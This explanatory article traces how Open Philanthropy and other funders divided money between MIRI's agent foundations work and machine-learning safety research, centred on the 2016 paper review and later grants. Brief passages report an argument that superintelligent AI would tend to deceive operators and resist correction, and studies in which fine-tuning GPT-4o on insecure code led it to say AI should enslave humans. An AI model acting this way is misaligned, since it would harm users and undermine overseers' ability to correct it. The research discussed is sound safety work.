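# How philanthropic and government funding shifted between agent foundations and machine-learning safety research

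## Two kinds of alignment research and who pays for them

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence systems do what their designers and users want. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asks how to create agents "that behave in accordance with the user's intentions". This is difficult because engineers cannot write an intention into a system directly, so they train the system to do well on something they can measure. Developers of language models, for example, first train them to predict the next piece of text on a web page. Ouyang and colleagues, quoted in *Desired behaviors*, pointed out that this objective differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

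The worry is greater for more capable systems. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that more resources help with nearly any goal, so a system smarter than people would by default have incentives to acquire resources, deceive its operators and resist correction.

Two research programmes address this problem. Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on how an ideal reasoning agent should form beliefs, make decisions and trust its successors. Machine-learning-based (ML-based) safety research involves studying, training or testing machine-learning systems, or proving results about how they learn. Since 2015, a few philanthropic funders, and later some government bodies, have had to decide how much of each to fund.

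### Agent foundations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, was the main center of agent foundations research until 2024. Its researchers believed that testing a very capable system is not enough, because the system will meet situations that the tests left out. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a formal account of the problem first, and they drew an analogy with chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through the tree of all possible moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but trees and backtracking became the basic concepts of practical chess programs. In *Ask MIRI Anything AMA*, a public question-and-answer thread, MIRI staff described a similar method. They asked how one would achieve an outcome in principle, for instance with unlimited computing power, and left practical systems for later.

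One of their questions was how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved. Suppose a reasoner knows how to compute the digits of π but has not had time to reach the 87,653rd. One in ten seems like the right probability that this digit is a 7, but standard probability theory rules that out because it assumes a reasoner already knows every consequence of what it knows. The theory requires that if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B). If the digit is in fact a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so the reasoner must be at least as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

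In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) proposed getting around this by treating probabilities as market prices. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise, so a probability of 50% means anyone can buy or sell the share for 50 cents. Their criterion for good reasoning is, very roughly, that no polynomial-time trading strategy can earn unlimited profits against these prices while risking only a finite amount.

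Suppose a reasoner keeps pricing "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents for ever larger n. A trader who sells a share each time collects 20 cents per sale and pays out a dollar about once in ten sales, so the trader's profit grows without limit. The criterion rules this out, so a reasoner that meets it must settle on a price near 10 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that meets the criterion and proved that many other desirable properties follow from meeting it. They called the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" because it wastes resources and its guarantees hold only in the long run.

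MIRI's researchers also asked when an agent can trust a modified version of itself. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares considered the case where this successor is far more intelligent than the original agent. If the original could predict everything its successor would do, the successor would be no smarter, so the original needs a general argument for trusting it. The natural argument is that the successor reasons much as the original does and the original's reasoning is sound, so the successor's reasoning is sound too.

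Under Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. An agent that relies on proofs in such a system therefore cannot prove that a successor using the same system is free of contradictions. A system that could prove this would be inconsistent. Soares and Fallenstein listed this "Löbian obstacle" as an open problem, with partial solutions in toy models.

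### Safety research on machine-learning systems

ML-based safety research usually begins with a system that somebody has already trained. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further on a small set of examples. They used 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw, with no comment or explanation. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers 20% of the time on a set of selected questions unrelated to code, for instance saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers to these questions.

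In the control experiments, training on secure code did not produce the effect, which Betley and colleagues call emergent misalignment. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for a class. They therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the examples matters more than their content.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a preprint, researchers looked for the cause inside the model and identified a small set of directions in its internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. These directions exist before any fine-tuning, and four unrelated domains share them. When the researchers removed them throughout fine-tuning, the rate of broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. When they added them to a model that had not been fine-tuned, misalignment appeared and rose with the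 amount added, up to 45.4%. Removing the same directions from the updates to the model's weights made no difference.

The two programmes also developed different vocabularies. Richard Ngo (2026), in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, uses "ontology" to mean the set of concepts a community uses to describe AI systems. In the ML ontology of the 2010s, a researcher gave an agent a goal by writing a reward function, a formula that scores its behaviour. Even the idea of instructing an AI in plain language did not fit this ontology. The alignment ontology included corrigibility (a system's readiness to accept correction), situational awareness (its understanding of what it is and the circumstances it is in) and the distinction between inner and outer alignment. Outer alignment concerns whether designers specified the right goal, and inner alignment concerns whether the trained system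 adopted it.

Machine-learning researchers have since adopted some of these ideas, though in Ngo's view without much principle. He also thinks Open Philanthropy's push for engagement with the ML ontology was a mistake. The ontologies do not match the research programmes exactly. For example, Betley and colleagues used ordinary machine-learning experiments to study a question about misalignment.

### What each kind of work needs

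Agent foundations research is cheap. In *Agent foundations* (2025), Alex Altair describes spending his working days reading mathematics books, pacing around thinking and trying to prove theorems, and he finds it hard even to imagine how an experiment would be relevant. A researcher like this needs a salary and some colleagues who can follow the argument, so nearly all the money goes on people.

ML-based research needs salaries too, along with computing and access to models. For one comparison, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned five copies of a language model with 32 billion parameters and compared them with six copies of a related model, using GPT-4o to score the answers. This work costs money, but many kinds of institution can host it. Betley and eight coauthors list five universities, two nonprofits and the UK AI Security Institute as affiliations, and one of the nine lists none. An earlier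 version of the paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning, and a later one in *Nature*. A doctoral student can build an academic career on publications like these, and the same skills can lead to a job at an AI company.

Theorists have had fewer places to publish. From about 2015 they posted results on the Agent Foundations Forum, which the AI Alignment Forum replaced in 2018, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry. The organisers of ILIAD, a conference of about 120 people, wrote in *Proceedings of ILIAD* that there was "currently nothing like an academic journal on alignment", and tried publishing a volume of proceedings. Another group plans a peer-reviewed journal for foundational work that existing outlets underserve, according to *An alignment journal coming soon*. Established venues do accept some theory, including a MIRI paper on machine-checked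 proofs that appeared at a theorem-proving conference in 2015.

Research without a recognised subfield lacks professors to train the students who would later review papers and sit on the panels that award public money. When Open Philanthropy explained a grant to MIRI in 2016, it said that MIRI's work did not always fall within any academic subfield and that few people were clearly qualified to assess it. It expected MIRI to draw less money from traditional sources than most other research it might support. A logician with a university post can work on the same questions on a university salary, but a theorist outside a university has no such salary and no product to sell, and so depends on donors.

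Donors have a hard time judging agent foundations research. One reader of Altair's essay asked why anyone should fund the field if its theories had no bearing on humans or current AI models, the nearest things to agents that anyone can test. Another replied that Turing machines and information theory also came from first-principles thinking. The critic answered that such ideas succeeded only after scientists had tested them by experiment and discarded the wrong ones. A donor who sides with Altair must pay for years of work without experimental results, and must trust someone's opinion on whether the theorems are the right ones.

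### The funders and their grants

The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety is Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In 2016 it was a joint project of Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell (MIRI, 2016). Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, pays for most of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) makes small grants to individuals and new projects.

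Two public bodies began funding this work later. The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the US agency that supports basic research, largely at universities. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, launched the Alignment Project, an international grant fund for alignment research, in July 2025.

The form of a grant matters as much as its size because it determines who chooses the research question. An organisation can spend general support on any of its work, so its leaders decide what to study. A project grant funds a specific plan, usually one that the researcher wrote and the funder approved. A fellowship supports a person, often a doctoral student, who can change topic within the limits set by the adviser and the fellowship's terms.

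In a call for proposals, the funder first states publicly what kinds of work are eligible, then chooses among the applications. If the call is for experiments on neural networks, a theorist has nothing to submit. In regranting, the funder gives another person or organisation a budget to distribute, and that regrantor chooses what to fund. A theorist whom a large foundation has turned down may still find a regrantor who likes the work.

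### MIRI to the middle of 2016

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Open Philanthropy, it spent several years mainly explaining the risks of advanced AI to the public and to intellectuals, and it co-hosted a conference, the Singularity Summit. In 2013 it took its present name and made technical research its main activity. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) introduced the research programme, with supporting papers on six problems, including logical uncertainty, reasoning about self-improving agents and corrigibility.

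MIRI was a small organization that took in about $1.6 million in 2015 and spent $1.65 million. When Open Philanthropy reviewed its finances in 2016, MIRI had between $2.4 and $2.6 million in reserve. Much of its income came from fundraising drives and individual gifts, including $300,000 from Blake Borgeson in 2016. Nate Soares, then its executive director, told Open Philanthropy that with a budget of $3–4 million a year and two years of reserves, he would spend no additional time on fundraising. That budget would have paid for nine core researchers, four to eight supporting researchers and other staff. He would have put any further money into prizes for solving open problems in AI safety.

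In May 2016, MIRI announced a second research agenda in *A new MIRI research program with a machine learning focus* (MIRI, 2016). Three researchers, half of its team, would spend most of their time for at least a year on what to do if something like then-current machine learning led to human-level AI. MIRI made the change because of recent progress in deep learning, and it also expected the new topics to make collaboration with machine-learning researchers easier. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) set out eight research areas under the agenda. At about the same time, MIRI added "Agent Foundations" to the title of its 2014 agenda to distinguish the two.

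The second agenda shows how far the two categories overlap. It concerned learning systems, so it belongs with ML-based safety research, but much of it was theory. One problem was how a classifier could detect that its training data leave a case undecided. For example, if every training photograph of a tank was taken on a cloudy day, the classifier should ask a human about a tank in sunshine. Another problem was how to build a system with no incentive to cause or prevent its own shutdown, which the 2014 agenda had already posed for idealised agents. MIRI's theorists, in turn, wrote a 2016 paper on online learning, a standard topic in machine-learning theory, as a step towards logical induction.

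A recipient's name alone does not show what kind of research a grant funded. When Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, after a critical review of its agent-foundations papers, MIRI announced that the money would support both its agent-foundations and machine-learning safety research.

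## Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of agent foundations

Open Philanthropy had talked informally with MIRI for years, and those conversations helped persuade it to make AI risk a focus area. When deciding whether to fund MIRI, it found the research especially hard to judge, so it organised a review of individual papers and published a long account of its decision. The largest grant it considered was $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers.

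### How the review worked

MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, because it wanted to know what an additional hire would contribute and to avoid older work that MIRI might have done with Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers.

The other three advisers were Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of the four read each written paper in detail. Open Philanthropy also commissioned eight outside reviewers (seven computer science professors and one graduate student), though its paper-by-paper count comes to only seven outside reviews. Three papers had two outside reviewers each, and a fourth had one because few people had the right background. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result and wanted it kept confidential,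 so it presented the work in person to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk.

*Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016) reprints an email in which Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, explained how the outside reviewers' job differed from the advisers'. The outside reviewers would judge whether the arguments were reasonable, whether the results were new and hard to get, and whether the results improved the understanding of reasoning under deductive limits. The advisers would judge how far the papers advanced MIRI's agenda and whether more results like them would reduce the risk from AI.

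Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and its relevance to safety, and talked with MIRI's staff many times. After the reviews were finished, he, Beckstead, executive director Holden Karnofsky and the advisers met for a full day to discuss them.

### The five results

All five results belonged to what MIRI called "highly reliable agent design". The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* describes this as the problem of designing agents that reason well and behave as intended, even in situations their programmers never foresaw. One concerned a system's reasoning about systems like itself, and the other four concerned logical uncertainty.

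Fallenstein and Kumar's "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" (2015) dealt with self-trust, the problem behind the Löbian obstacle. A program cannot prove that a successor using the same logic is trustworthy, but it can check proofs in a slightly weaker logic. Fallenstein and Kumar implemented this idea in HOL, a logic used by existing proof-checking software. They assumed that enormous sets called inaccessible cardinals exist. If a statement can be proved in a copy of the logic embedded within HOL using n of these sets, nested in one another, then the statement is true outside the copy, provided that n + 1 of them exist. A program that can go through n rounds of upgrades may thus approve a successor that can go through n − 1, and so on.

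Kosoy's "Optimal Predictors" (2015), an unpublished draft, proposed a Bayesian notion of approximation algorithms.

"Inductive Coherence" (2016), by Garrabrant, Fallenstein, Demski and Soares, considered a program that takes a mathematical statement f and a number n and returns a probability M(n, f), which approaches a limit as n grows. Inductive coherence also requires the estimates to respect logical relations between statements while they are still converging. For example, the probabilities of two mutually exclusive claims should add up to at most 1, even while nobody knows which is true. The paper gave an algorithm that meets the definition, but its running time is doubly exponential in n. If it took 2^(2^n) steps, it would need about 4 billion steps for n = 5 and about 18 quintillion for n = 6.

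Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor's "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" (2016) was about a forecaster who learns each outcome late, as happens when the outcome is the result of a long computation. The forecaster can consult a set of prediction rules, called "experts", and would normally aim to do almost as well as the best one. No algorithm can guarantee this when delays grow without limit. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), an outside reviewer gave an example in which the nth outcome arrives about eⁿ steps late, so that after a million predictions the forecaster has seen only the first 13 outcomes. The paper therefore assumed that one expert always makes the best prediction the available observations allow, and gave an algorithm whose losses approach that expert's.

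The fifth result was logical induction, the market-based method of pricing mathematical claims, which a reviewer judged favourably in 2017. It grew out of the two papers by Garrabrant's group. Soares explained that the method in "Inductive Coherence" respects logical relations between claims, while the method in the paper on delays learns from observed patterns, such as the frequency of each digit in π. The simplest ways of doing these two things turned out to be incompatible. He thought neither paper was especially compelling on its own, and that the interesting part was this conflict and finding a way to resolve it.

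### What the reviewers concluded

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made "relatively limited progress" on agent foundations, and that the agenda had limited potential to reduce risks from advanced AI compared with other research Open Philanthropy might support. It was particularly tentative about the second conclusion, and some advisers thought that versions of MIRI's approach could have significant value if pursued effectively.

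Both groups of reviewers generally found the progress "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". In discussion, the advisers judged the reviewed output to be about what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They thought a supervised student would have done substantially more in that time.

The published reviews show where this impression came from. One outside reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results of the paper on delays in a day or two. The other thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct argument, and found several problems in the proof of the main theorem. Taylor later published clarifications. An outside reviewer of "Inductive Coherence" asked how the guarantee would help someone who needed an answer soon. That person would have to rely on M(n, f) for a small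 n, and the reviewer strongly suspected that no algorithm could determine how close that number was to its limit.

Fallenstein and Kumar's HOL paper was the exception, although Kosoy's draft also had some support in what Open Philanthropy called very mixed reviews. The outside reviewer of the HOL paper estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately, and called the results an important milestone towards the formal analysis of systems with some understanding of themselves. The reviewer also noted that nobody had yet applied the method to an actual self-updating program. One adviser thought the paper looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research. The adviser expected future AI systems to reason mostly by heuristics and use logic only when it helped, so they would never run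 into the problem the paper addressed.

The advisers raised this doubt about relevance throughout their reviews. One wanted to know whether a particular system was behaving reasonably now, and saw little value in guarantees about its behaviour in the limit. This adviser's example of good research was a correction to Q-learning, a common method for training a system by reward. Q-learning systematically overestimates how good a situation is, which in a reasoning system might amount to overconfidence. Researchers had recently developed a variant, double Q-learning, that fixes the error, and had used it to improve the performance of deep-learning systems.

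The advisers generally did not believe that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing risk. They had a strong consensus that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if someone developed transformative AI through deep learning within the next 20 years, or by 2036. Open Philanthropy uses "transformative AI" for systems that would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The advisers could agree on this without thinking that such a development was likely. Some of them said the papers would matter more in other circumstances, such as if AI systems were very different from those that deep learning seemed likely to produce.

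### How Open Philanthropy arrived at $500,000

Open Philanthropy thought it could justify giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It rejected the top figure mainly because of its reservations about the research. It settled on $500,000 because that sum would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI", which was that it saw substantial value in the organisation but did not endorse it strongly enough to meet all its funding needs. The sum was also close to what Open Philanthropy expected to recommend for strong academic grantees, though not the very strongest, but it did not consider MIRI's research alone to be worth as much as theirs.

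It gave several reasons for awarding a grant at all:

- Its assessment might be wrong, since MIRI had worked on these problems for many years when few others did.
- A grant could bring more researchers into AI safety without drawing them away from the leading AI laboratories. MIRI was also unusually pessimistic about standard approaches, and Open Philanthropy wanted somebody to study how those approaches might fail.
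- The research might improve. MIRI's technical programme was still young, and MIRI thought more highly of logical induction than of its earlier results. Its machine-learning agenda might also turn out better.
- MIRI had written about the problem of aligning AI with human values since at least 2001. The advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that it deserved some support in recognition of this.
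- It had helped other people and organisations get started, among them two that Open Philanthropy already funded.
- Its senior staff had given a considerable amount of time to the review, and Open Philanthropy expected to ask for much more.

Several of these reasons concern MIRI's history or its effect on other people, so the $500,000 grant is a poor measure of how much Open Philanthropy valued agent foundations research. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), Open Philanthropy recalled that it had kept the grant small because it was unconvinced by MIRI's approach relative to other directions and had trouble evaluating the work's technical quality.

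The grant was still large for MIRI, equal to about 30% of its 2015 spending. MIRI called it its largest grant to date and its second-largest single contribution. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016) records the award in August 2016 as general support, so MIRI could spend all of it on the research that the reviewers had criticised.

Open Philanthropy could pressure MIRI to change direction only through renewal. It saw a strong chance of another grant after a year, but planned a deeper reassessment after two. To renew its support then, it would probably need a stronger and easier-to-evaluate case for agent foundations, impressive results from MIRI's newer machine-learning agenda, or some other new benefit. It also objected to MIRI's limited contact with academia and lack of hands-on machine-learning experience, because its intuition was that safety research works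 best in close connection with leading machine-learning research. A theorist could reasonably conclude that machine-learning results would be easier to get funded. However, MIRI had already announced this second agenda in May, three months before the award.

### Objections to the review

The four advisers were hardly neutral, because they were judging whether agent foundations was worth funding after choosing a different approach to safety themselves. All four had just co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper that set out research problems for machine-learning systems. MIRI gave their affiliations as Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and UC Berkeley, and noted that Open Philanthropy had already expressed interest in funding work related to the paper.

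This matters more for the judgement on relevance than for the judgement on progress. Outside reviewers with expertise in logic and learning theory also found most of the work unimpressive, so the judgement on progress did not depend on the advisers alone. But those reviewers were not asked to assess the effect on AI risk, and the judgement on relevance came from the four advisers and Open Philanthropy's own staff.

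Christiano's involvement partly answers the charge of bias. He had worked with MIRI and co-authored its 2015 paper "Reflective Oracles". He had thought about the relevant topics for longer than the other advisers, and he tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that his optimism might come from a deeper understanding of the problem and of how MIRI's work could help. If so, the average view of the four advisers was too pessimistic. But one review of the HOL paper cited Christiano's published opinion as a reason to doubt that self-trust was a serious obstacle, so his optimism did not extend to every part of the agenda.

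MIRI had also predicted that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, and that this would probably be true whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If so, a negative review is weak evidence against such progress, because it would be nearly as likely with it as without it. Open Philanthropy replied that it saw no compelling alternative beyond the long conversations it was already having with researchers.

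Soares made numerical forecasts before the reviews began, but warned that he had not thought hard about them. The table compares his forecasts for the outside reviewers with what happened.

| Paper | Bad | Middling | Good | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL | 25% | 65% | 10% | The outside reviewer was enthusiastic |
| Optimal Predictors | 40% | 35% | 25% | Reviews were very mixed overall |
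| Inductive Coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | Neither outside reviewer was impressed |
| Asymptotic Convergence | 35% | 57% | 8% | Both outside reviewers were critical |

He was right about the last two papers, but he gave the HOL paper only a 10% chance of a good reception. He also said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result on delays incorrect, but one reviewer found that the proof did not establish the result. Reviewers who were merely put off by an unfamiliar style would probably not have distinguished between the papers this way.

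MIRI's objection is stronger in the case of logical induction. The outside reviewers saw two modest papers and could not see the logical induction result they led to. Given that result, MIRI said it was more confident than the reviewers that the papers had been steps in the right direction, though it acknowledged that its own explanations might have been weak. The choice of papers may also have hurt MIRI. Soares had counted the two papers as a single result, and his own list of the best five included another paper that Open Philanthropy did not review. That paper concerned whether agents that reason about one another can hold beliefs that allow for what the others will actually do. Soares gave it at least a 40% chance of being well received.

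Soares accepted many of the individual criticisms. He agreed with nearly all of one hostile review, and he did not claim that practical AI systems would be built on logic or that MIRI's algorithms should run on real computers. He took the doubly exponential running time mainly to show that the method was computable, unlike earlier ideal theories of induction. He also thought double Q-learning was worth working on, but expected the machine-learning community to do such work without MIRI's help.

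Soares attributed the disagreement to two other questions. The first was how hard it would be to align a smarter-than-human system without a principled understanding of how it reasons. He thought it would be much harder than the advisers did. The second was whether basic research could change which kind of advanced AI people build first. He thought it could, so deep learning being the likely route did not settle the matter for him. If he was right on both points, MIRI's research could matter because it differed from current practice. The reviewers had read papers about induction and proof, and judging those papers could not answer either question.

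### Dewey's assessment in 2017

Open Philanthropy's account left out the details of its reasoning about relevance. Dewey gave his own reasoning in 2017, estimating about a 10% chance that highly reliable agent design, if fully developed, would significantly help researchers build aligned AI.

Dewey began with what he considered the most persuasive case for the work. On this view, advanced AI will have enormous effects, and at some point people may be unable to intervene. Developers who lack a satisfying account of how a system should reason will make many mistakes in designing it, and even minor ones could be catastrophic, so they should develop such an account first. The argument does not depend on any particular failure, because the aim is to guard against failures nobody has thought of. Dewey agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying and that some design mistakes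 would be catastrophic.

He mainly doubted that the theory would apply to the systems people build, and he put the probability that it would at about 25%. He knew of no case where a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone fix or design a real one. The nearest precedent was AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he saw this as much weaker support than MIRI's argument required.

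He also counted it against the agenda that few AI researchers had become advocates for it. He took seriously the possibility that they had misunderstood it, because he believed MIRI's work on decision theory was good philosophy even though few professional philosophers championed it. But a few philosophers who had examined the decision theory work closely had vouched for it, and he had no similar endorsement of the work on reliable agents. Given both doubts, he put the chance that this work would help significantly at about 20% in a world with little other alignment research.

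Dewey halved this figure because other research existed. He was most hopeful about training AI systems to reason in ways that match human demonstrations or win human approval, an idea he took largely from Christiano. Such a system could do something very harmful only through a series of steps that people would endorse. It would not need a perfect model of human judgement, because even a rough one would show that people do not want the system to kill them. He was about 75% confident that research in this or other directions was more promising than MIRI's.

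Soares replied that basic theory had helped before, since researchers use Bayesian probability to justify and understand machine-learning methods. He hoped a theory of logical uncertainty would be similarly useful. He also cited the programming language C as an example of how a small early choice can cause lasting trouble. In the early 1970s, its designers decided to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and the decision was still causing security flaws decades later.

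A 10% chance of significant help could justify a lot of spending on a problem this serious, so Dewey considered what else the money would achieve. He expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical grants to come from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and the risks of advanced AI. Agent foundations did little for that aim because it attracted few machine-learning researchers. In its favour, other funders were likely to neglect it, and MIRI could use more money immediately. He wanted enough of the work to continue that researchers could discover if it was more important than it looked. MIRI's existing size seemed about right for this, and he was ambivalent about funding its growth.

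## MIRI's later grants and the closing of its theory team

Although Dewey was ambivalent about paying for MIRI to grow, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million later in 2017 and made two more grants by 2020. All of these grants were for general support, like the $500,000 grant in 2016.

| Award | Amount | How Open Philanthropy set the sum |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | Staff decided after the review of MIRI's papers |
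| October 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years | About half of MIRI's expected budget |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years | Average of a committee's votes |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 over two years | Average of a committee's votes |
| Total | $14,606,250 | |

### One favourable review

The main reason for the 2017 increase was a single review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy did not name the reviewer, but described them as a machine-learning researcher interested in AI safety. It said the field generally regarded the reviewer as outstanding, and that at least one of its close advisers agreed. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

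After the review, the balance of advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical that MIRI's research on agent foundations was valuable. But it had become more confident that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of turning out to be extremely valuable, given how different it was from other work on AI safety. As with Dewey's 10% estimate, a small chance of great value could justify a grant.

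One reviewer's enthusiasm is limited evidence, and Open Philanthropy said it would not generally make a comparable grant to any laboratory on that basis alone. It also gave weight to MIRI's history, its distinctive perspective and the values the two organisations shared, much as it had in 2016.

The other reason for the increase was that Open Philanthropy had become less worried about how a large grant to MIRI would be interpreted. In 2016 it had made few grants in AI safety, so a large one to MIRI might have looked like a strong endorsement. By late 2017 it had made several more.

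The new assessment also settled a public bet. A critic of MIRI had bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would not judge MIRI's research more favourably, with the money going to a charity of the winner's choice. The critic conceded, and Shulman directed the money to MIRI.

According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project*, Open Philanthropy set the grant at $1.25 million a year, half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend in 2018–2020, and made the increase conditional on MIRI raising the other half elsewhere. Open Philanthropy usually avoided providing more than half of an organisation's money so that the organisation would not depend too heavily on it. Under this rule, a theory group with few other donors could not expect much from Open Philanthropy, even if its research was good.

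MIRI had other donors. In July 2017, three months before the grant, it announced that an investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum had given it $1.01 million, MIRI's largest donation up to then (MIRI 2017). It had also added four full-time researchers, two of whom, Abram Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, had already co-written papers on logical uncertainty with Garrabrant. Jessica Taylor, the first author of MIRI's machine-learning agenda, had left. So MIRI was already hiring theorists and had lost a leader of its machine-learning work before Open Philanthropy's larger grants began.

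### How the committee set the 2019 and 2020 grants

Open Philanthropy normally had one programme officer recommend each grant. It tried using a committee for several of its largest grantees in effective altruism, a movement concerned with working out how to do the most good with limited resources. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes a small group of its own staff and trusted outside advisers who knew the organisations. The members read material the organisations submitted and met to discuss it, including how much more money each organisation could use. Each member then voted on how to divide a set budget among the grantees, with the option of saving some for later, and Open Philanthropy averaged the votes to set the final amounts.

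Open Philanthropy averaged the members' preferred amounts, rather than deciding by majority or consensus, because it wanted to leave room for individual judgement. One member who thought very highly of MIRI could therefore raise its grant without persuading anyone else. For example, if three members wanted to give MIRI $2 million, $3 million and $7 million, the average would be $4 million, although two of the three preferred less.

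Unlike the 2016 reviewers, who had judged particular papers, the committee had to decide how much MIRI should get relative to other organisations, most of which did no technical research. For example, it also set the size of two grants, totalling $7.5 million, to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the effective altruism community. A member could vote for MIRI because of its people or its influence on that community, without having an opinion on its latest theorems.

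Open Philanthropy published no new assessment of MIRI's research with either grant. In 2019 and again in 2020, it wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had in its earlier accounts. The rise from $500,000 to $7.7 million therefore does not show that Open Philanthropy had grown more confident in agent foundations. It said it felt that it was not giving these grantees the oversight and vetting it would have liked, and that it suspected individual donors sometimes thought its investigations were deeper than they were.

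The committee also exceeded the half-share of MIRI's budget that Open Philanthropy had aimed for in 2017. MIRI calculated that the new money and the second half of the 2019 grant (about $1.06 million) together came to $4.38 million a year for two years, roughly 60% of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021.

### Ben Delo's share, and whether there was a later grant

MIRI initially announced that $1.46 million of the 2020 grant came from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency trading platform BitMEX, who had agreed to fund some of Open Philanthropy's grants jointly. Open Philanthropy dropped the partnership after prosecutors charged him. Open Philanthropy never received money from Delo, according to an update to Karnofsky's *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo* (2019), and Moskovitz and Tuna paid for everything he had been expected to cover. MIRI received the full $7.7 million.

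There is no sign of a later general-support grant from Open Philanthropy. In May 2025, the 2020 grant was still the newest one to MIRI on Open Philanthropy's website. However, MIRI's *Top Contributors*, updated in April 2026, lists $15,925,143 from Open Philanthropy, about $1.3 million more than the four grants total.

Smaller grants probably explain some of the difference. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program* records $150,000 in June 2018 for stipends to programmers considering a move into AI safety. Open Philanthropy also sent $100,000 and later $50,000 through MIRI to AI Impacts, a group that studies strategic questions about advanced AI. About $1 million of the difference remains unexplained. Part of it may be matching funds, because MIRI's totals include those that a donor's gifts brought in.

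Open Philanthropy made no new grant to MIRI after 2020, but this does not mean that it turned MIRI down. MIRI ran no fundraisers between 2019 and 2025, because it had received a lot of money in 2020 and 2021 and was spending less on research. Open Philanthropy also disbanded the committee in February 2022, around when the two-year grant would have run out.

### What MIRI did with the money

About 97% of the $14.6 million came in or after 2017, when MIRI made a different kind of research its main focus. MIRI later described its work in 2017–2020 as "engineering-heavy". In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares explained that the central project was a search for practical new foundations for AI systems that people could align. He and his colleagues did not want to rely on gradient descent, which trains neural networks through repeated small adjustments.

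This project fits neither research programme well. It involved more building than agent foundations did, but it aimed to replace the usual methods of machine learning rather than study the systems they produce. MIRI also kept most of the work private by default, so outside researchers could not have judged it as they had judged the papers in 2016.

MIRI's theorists continued their work, and in 2020 MIRI considered two pieces of theory its most interesting public work of the year. One was Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames. The usual model of an agent assumes an agent and an environment connected by a fixed channel for observations and actions. In Garrabrant's framework, the boundary between agent and environment depends on how one divides up the situation. The other was infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, which deals with a reasoner whose hypotheses may all be false. A standard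 Bayesian reasoner shifts its confidence towards the hypotheses that best predict what it sees, but standard Bayesian theory offers weaker guarantees when none of the reasoner's hypotheses is true.

MIRI warned that its public output did not represent its research as a whole. The $14.6 million is therefore an upper limit on how much of Open Philanthropy's general support went to agent foundations, and the real figure is probably much lower.

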